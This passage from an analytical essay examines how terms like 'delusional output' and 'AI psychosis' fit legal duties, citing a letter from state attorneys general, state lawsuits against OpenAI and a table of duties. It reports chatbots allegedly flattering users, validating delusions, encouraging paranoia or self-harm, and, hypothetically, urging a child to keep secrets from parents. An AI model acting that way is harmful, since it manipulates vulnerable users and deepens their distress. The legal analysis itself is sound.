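The definition less clearly covers some replies that could feed a delusion. If a man suspects his colleagues of plotting and a chatbot praises his powers of observation, the reply may contain nothing false, and prosecutors would then have to argue that it was likely to mislead him. The letter's definition of sycophancy fits this case better because it includes validating doubts, fuelling anger and reinforcing negative emotions.

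Elsewhere in the letter, the attorneys general use the clinical sense, writing that chatbots "encouraged users' delusions or assured users that they were not delusional". They also want companies to report areas where models could "exhibit bias, sycophancy, or delusions", which attributes the delusions to the model. In one reply they quote as harmful, a chatbot assured a user that "you're not hallucinating this", using "hallucinate" in its original sense, about a person.

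An employee who receives a report of "delusion" needs to know whether an AI produced false text or a user is in danger. NIST lists these problems as separate risks, confabulation and "human-AI configuration", the second of which includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement.

The broad definition would also make some of the letter's 16 requested safeguards unworkable if companies followed them literally. One asks companies to publicly log incidents of sycophantic and delusional output and publish the specific changes they made to training data in response. That would be reasonable after a chatbot encourages a suicide, but not after it gives the wrong date for a bridge. Other requests are narrower, asking companies to notify users of "potentially harmful" outputs and to recall a product if they cannot stem "dangerous" ones. The words "harmful" and "dangerous" limit the scope of these requests,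 as the definition of "delusional" should have done.

The attorneys general's letter does not make law. It cites legal duties to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices, and protect children's privacy online. These duties do not depend on the term "delusional output", so a company could show that the term is muddled and still breach all four.

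The law firm Fox Rothschild repeated the phrase in the title of its summary for companies, *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), and Storyboard18 did so in the headline of a news report, *State Attorneys General warn AI giants to fix "delusional" chatbot outputs* (2025). Readers of those headlines did not see the footnote and could easily have concluded that the chatbots were deluded.

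### The suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share lawyers and contain large identical passages. The same allegation from eight states is therefore not eight independent pieces of evidence.

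Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Another allegation is that it can reinforce delusional thinking (Xinhua, 2026, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*). The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change the product. OpenAI says it already has protections for younger users, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks.

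The states are suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws, accusing it of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose risks it knew about. Their claim centres on false statements by the company itself. In *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI*, the Arizona Attorney General's office accuses the company of deceiving the state's residents about how safe ChatGPT is.

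Suppose a company told parents that its chatbot was safe for teenagers while its own tests showed that long conversations could strengthen delusions. The parents would have been misled even if the chatbot had never made a factual error, and a state could argue this without producing a teenager with a diagnosis. The company's knowledge would be central to the case. An internal report about "AI psychosis" would show that the company had heard of the problem, even if the phrase described it badly, so a familiar name for a fault could help the states in a way that it did not help Walters.

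Florida sued OpenAI in June. The state's claims include negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices (Gold, *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children*). It also alleges that the company actively downplayed dangerous errors (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI's use of the word "hallucination" would be weak evidence of deception, even if a lawyer argued that the word itself downplays errors, because independent researchers and OpenAI's critics use it too.

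People who sue on their own behalf usually have to prove that the product injured them. Allan Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur mentioned in Chandra and colleagues' paper on delusional spirals, is suing OpenAI. His *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed by Tech Justice Law, alleges that ChatGPT manipulated him into experiencing delusions in May 2025, although he had no history of mental illness and had used it for work for nearly two years.

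To support that allegation, his lawyers will want evidence of what he believed, when he began to believe it and what ChatGPT had written by then. A dated chat log and a psychiatrist's account of his symptoms would be far more useful to them than the label "AI psychosis", which presupposes the causal link they have to prove.

### What each duty depends on

Some laws apply before any harm occurs. According to Brookings, new laws in California and New York address emotional dependence by requiring disclosures when people interact with simulated personas. A company can break such a rule even if everything the persona says is true and the user is well. But a disclosure may not be enough to protect a user who is already losing touch with reality. Google says Gemini told Jonathan Gavalas it was an AI, and he allegedly still came to believe it was conscious.

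Chatbots that offer therapy raise the question of licensing. In their letter, the attorneys general write that it is illegal to give mental health advice without a licence, and cite statutes from states including Arizona, Maryland and New Jersey. Licensing rules depend on the service offered, so unlicensed advice can break them even if it is sound. It is less clear how these rules apply when a user asks a general-purpose chatbot about his depression.

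The attorneys general also cite laws that protect children. Maryland prohibits companies from encouraging children to act against their own best interests, and requires them to assess the impact of their online products. A company could break the first rule if its chatbot persuaded a child to keep secrets from her parents, even if the chatbot said nothing false.

The table shows what someone would generally have to prove under each kind of duty. Details vary between states and countries.

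| Duty | False output from the chatbot | Effect on a person | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid negligent misrepresentation (*Moffatt*) | Yes, or misleading | Reasonable reliance and a loss | No |
| Avoid defamation (*Walters*) | Yes | A reasonable reader would take it as fact | No |
| Check citations before filing them | Yes, in the cases of invented precedents | No | No |
| Avoid deceiving consumers (the eight states) | No, the company's own claims are at issue | Consumers are likely to be misled | No |
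| Avoid negligence and defective products (Florida) | No | An injury that the product helped cause | No, but it can help prove a psychiatric injury |
| Disclose a simulated persona | No | No | No |
| Hold a licence to give mental health advice | No | No | No |

None of these duties requires a diagnosis or uses "hallucination" or "AI psychosis" as its test, which probably explains why the labels have had so little visible effect on rulings. They could do more damage if legislators wrote them into statutes.

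A law that limited a model's "hallucination rate" would let developers choose the definition that gave the lowest figure. A ban on "delusional outputs", as the attorneys general define them, would cover a story written for a novelist and told by a lonely robot, if the robot's voice counts as anthropomorphic. A law that made companies liable for "AI psychosis" could be too narrow. The phrase is not a diagnosis, so if a chatbot made a man's mania worse, the company could argue that he had bipolar disorder and fell outside the law.

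Legislators could avoid these disputes by describing the conduct they want. For example, they could require companies to stop their chatbots from claiming to be conscious, test how the chatbots respond when a user describes a secret mission over many messages, and publish the results. An inspector could check all of that without deciding whether the user was psychotic or what to call the chatbot's mistakes.
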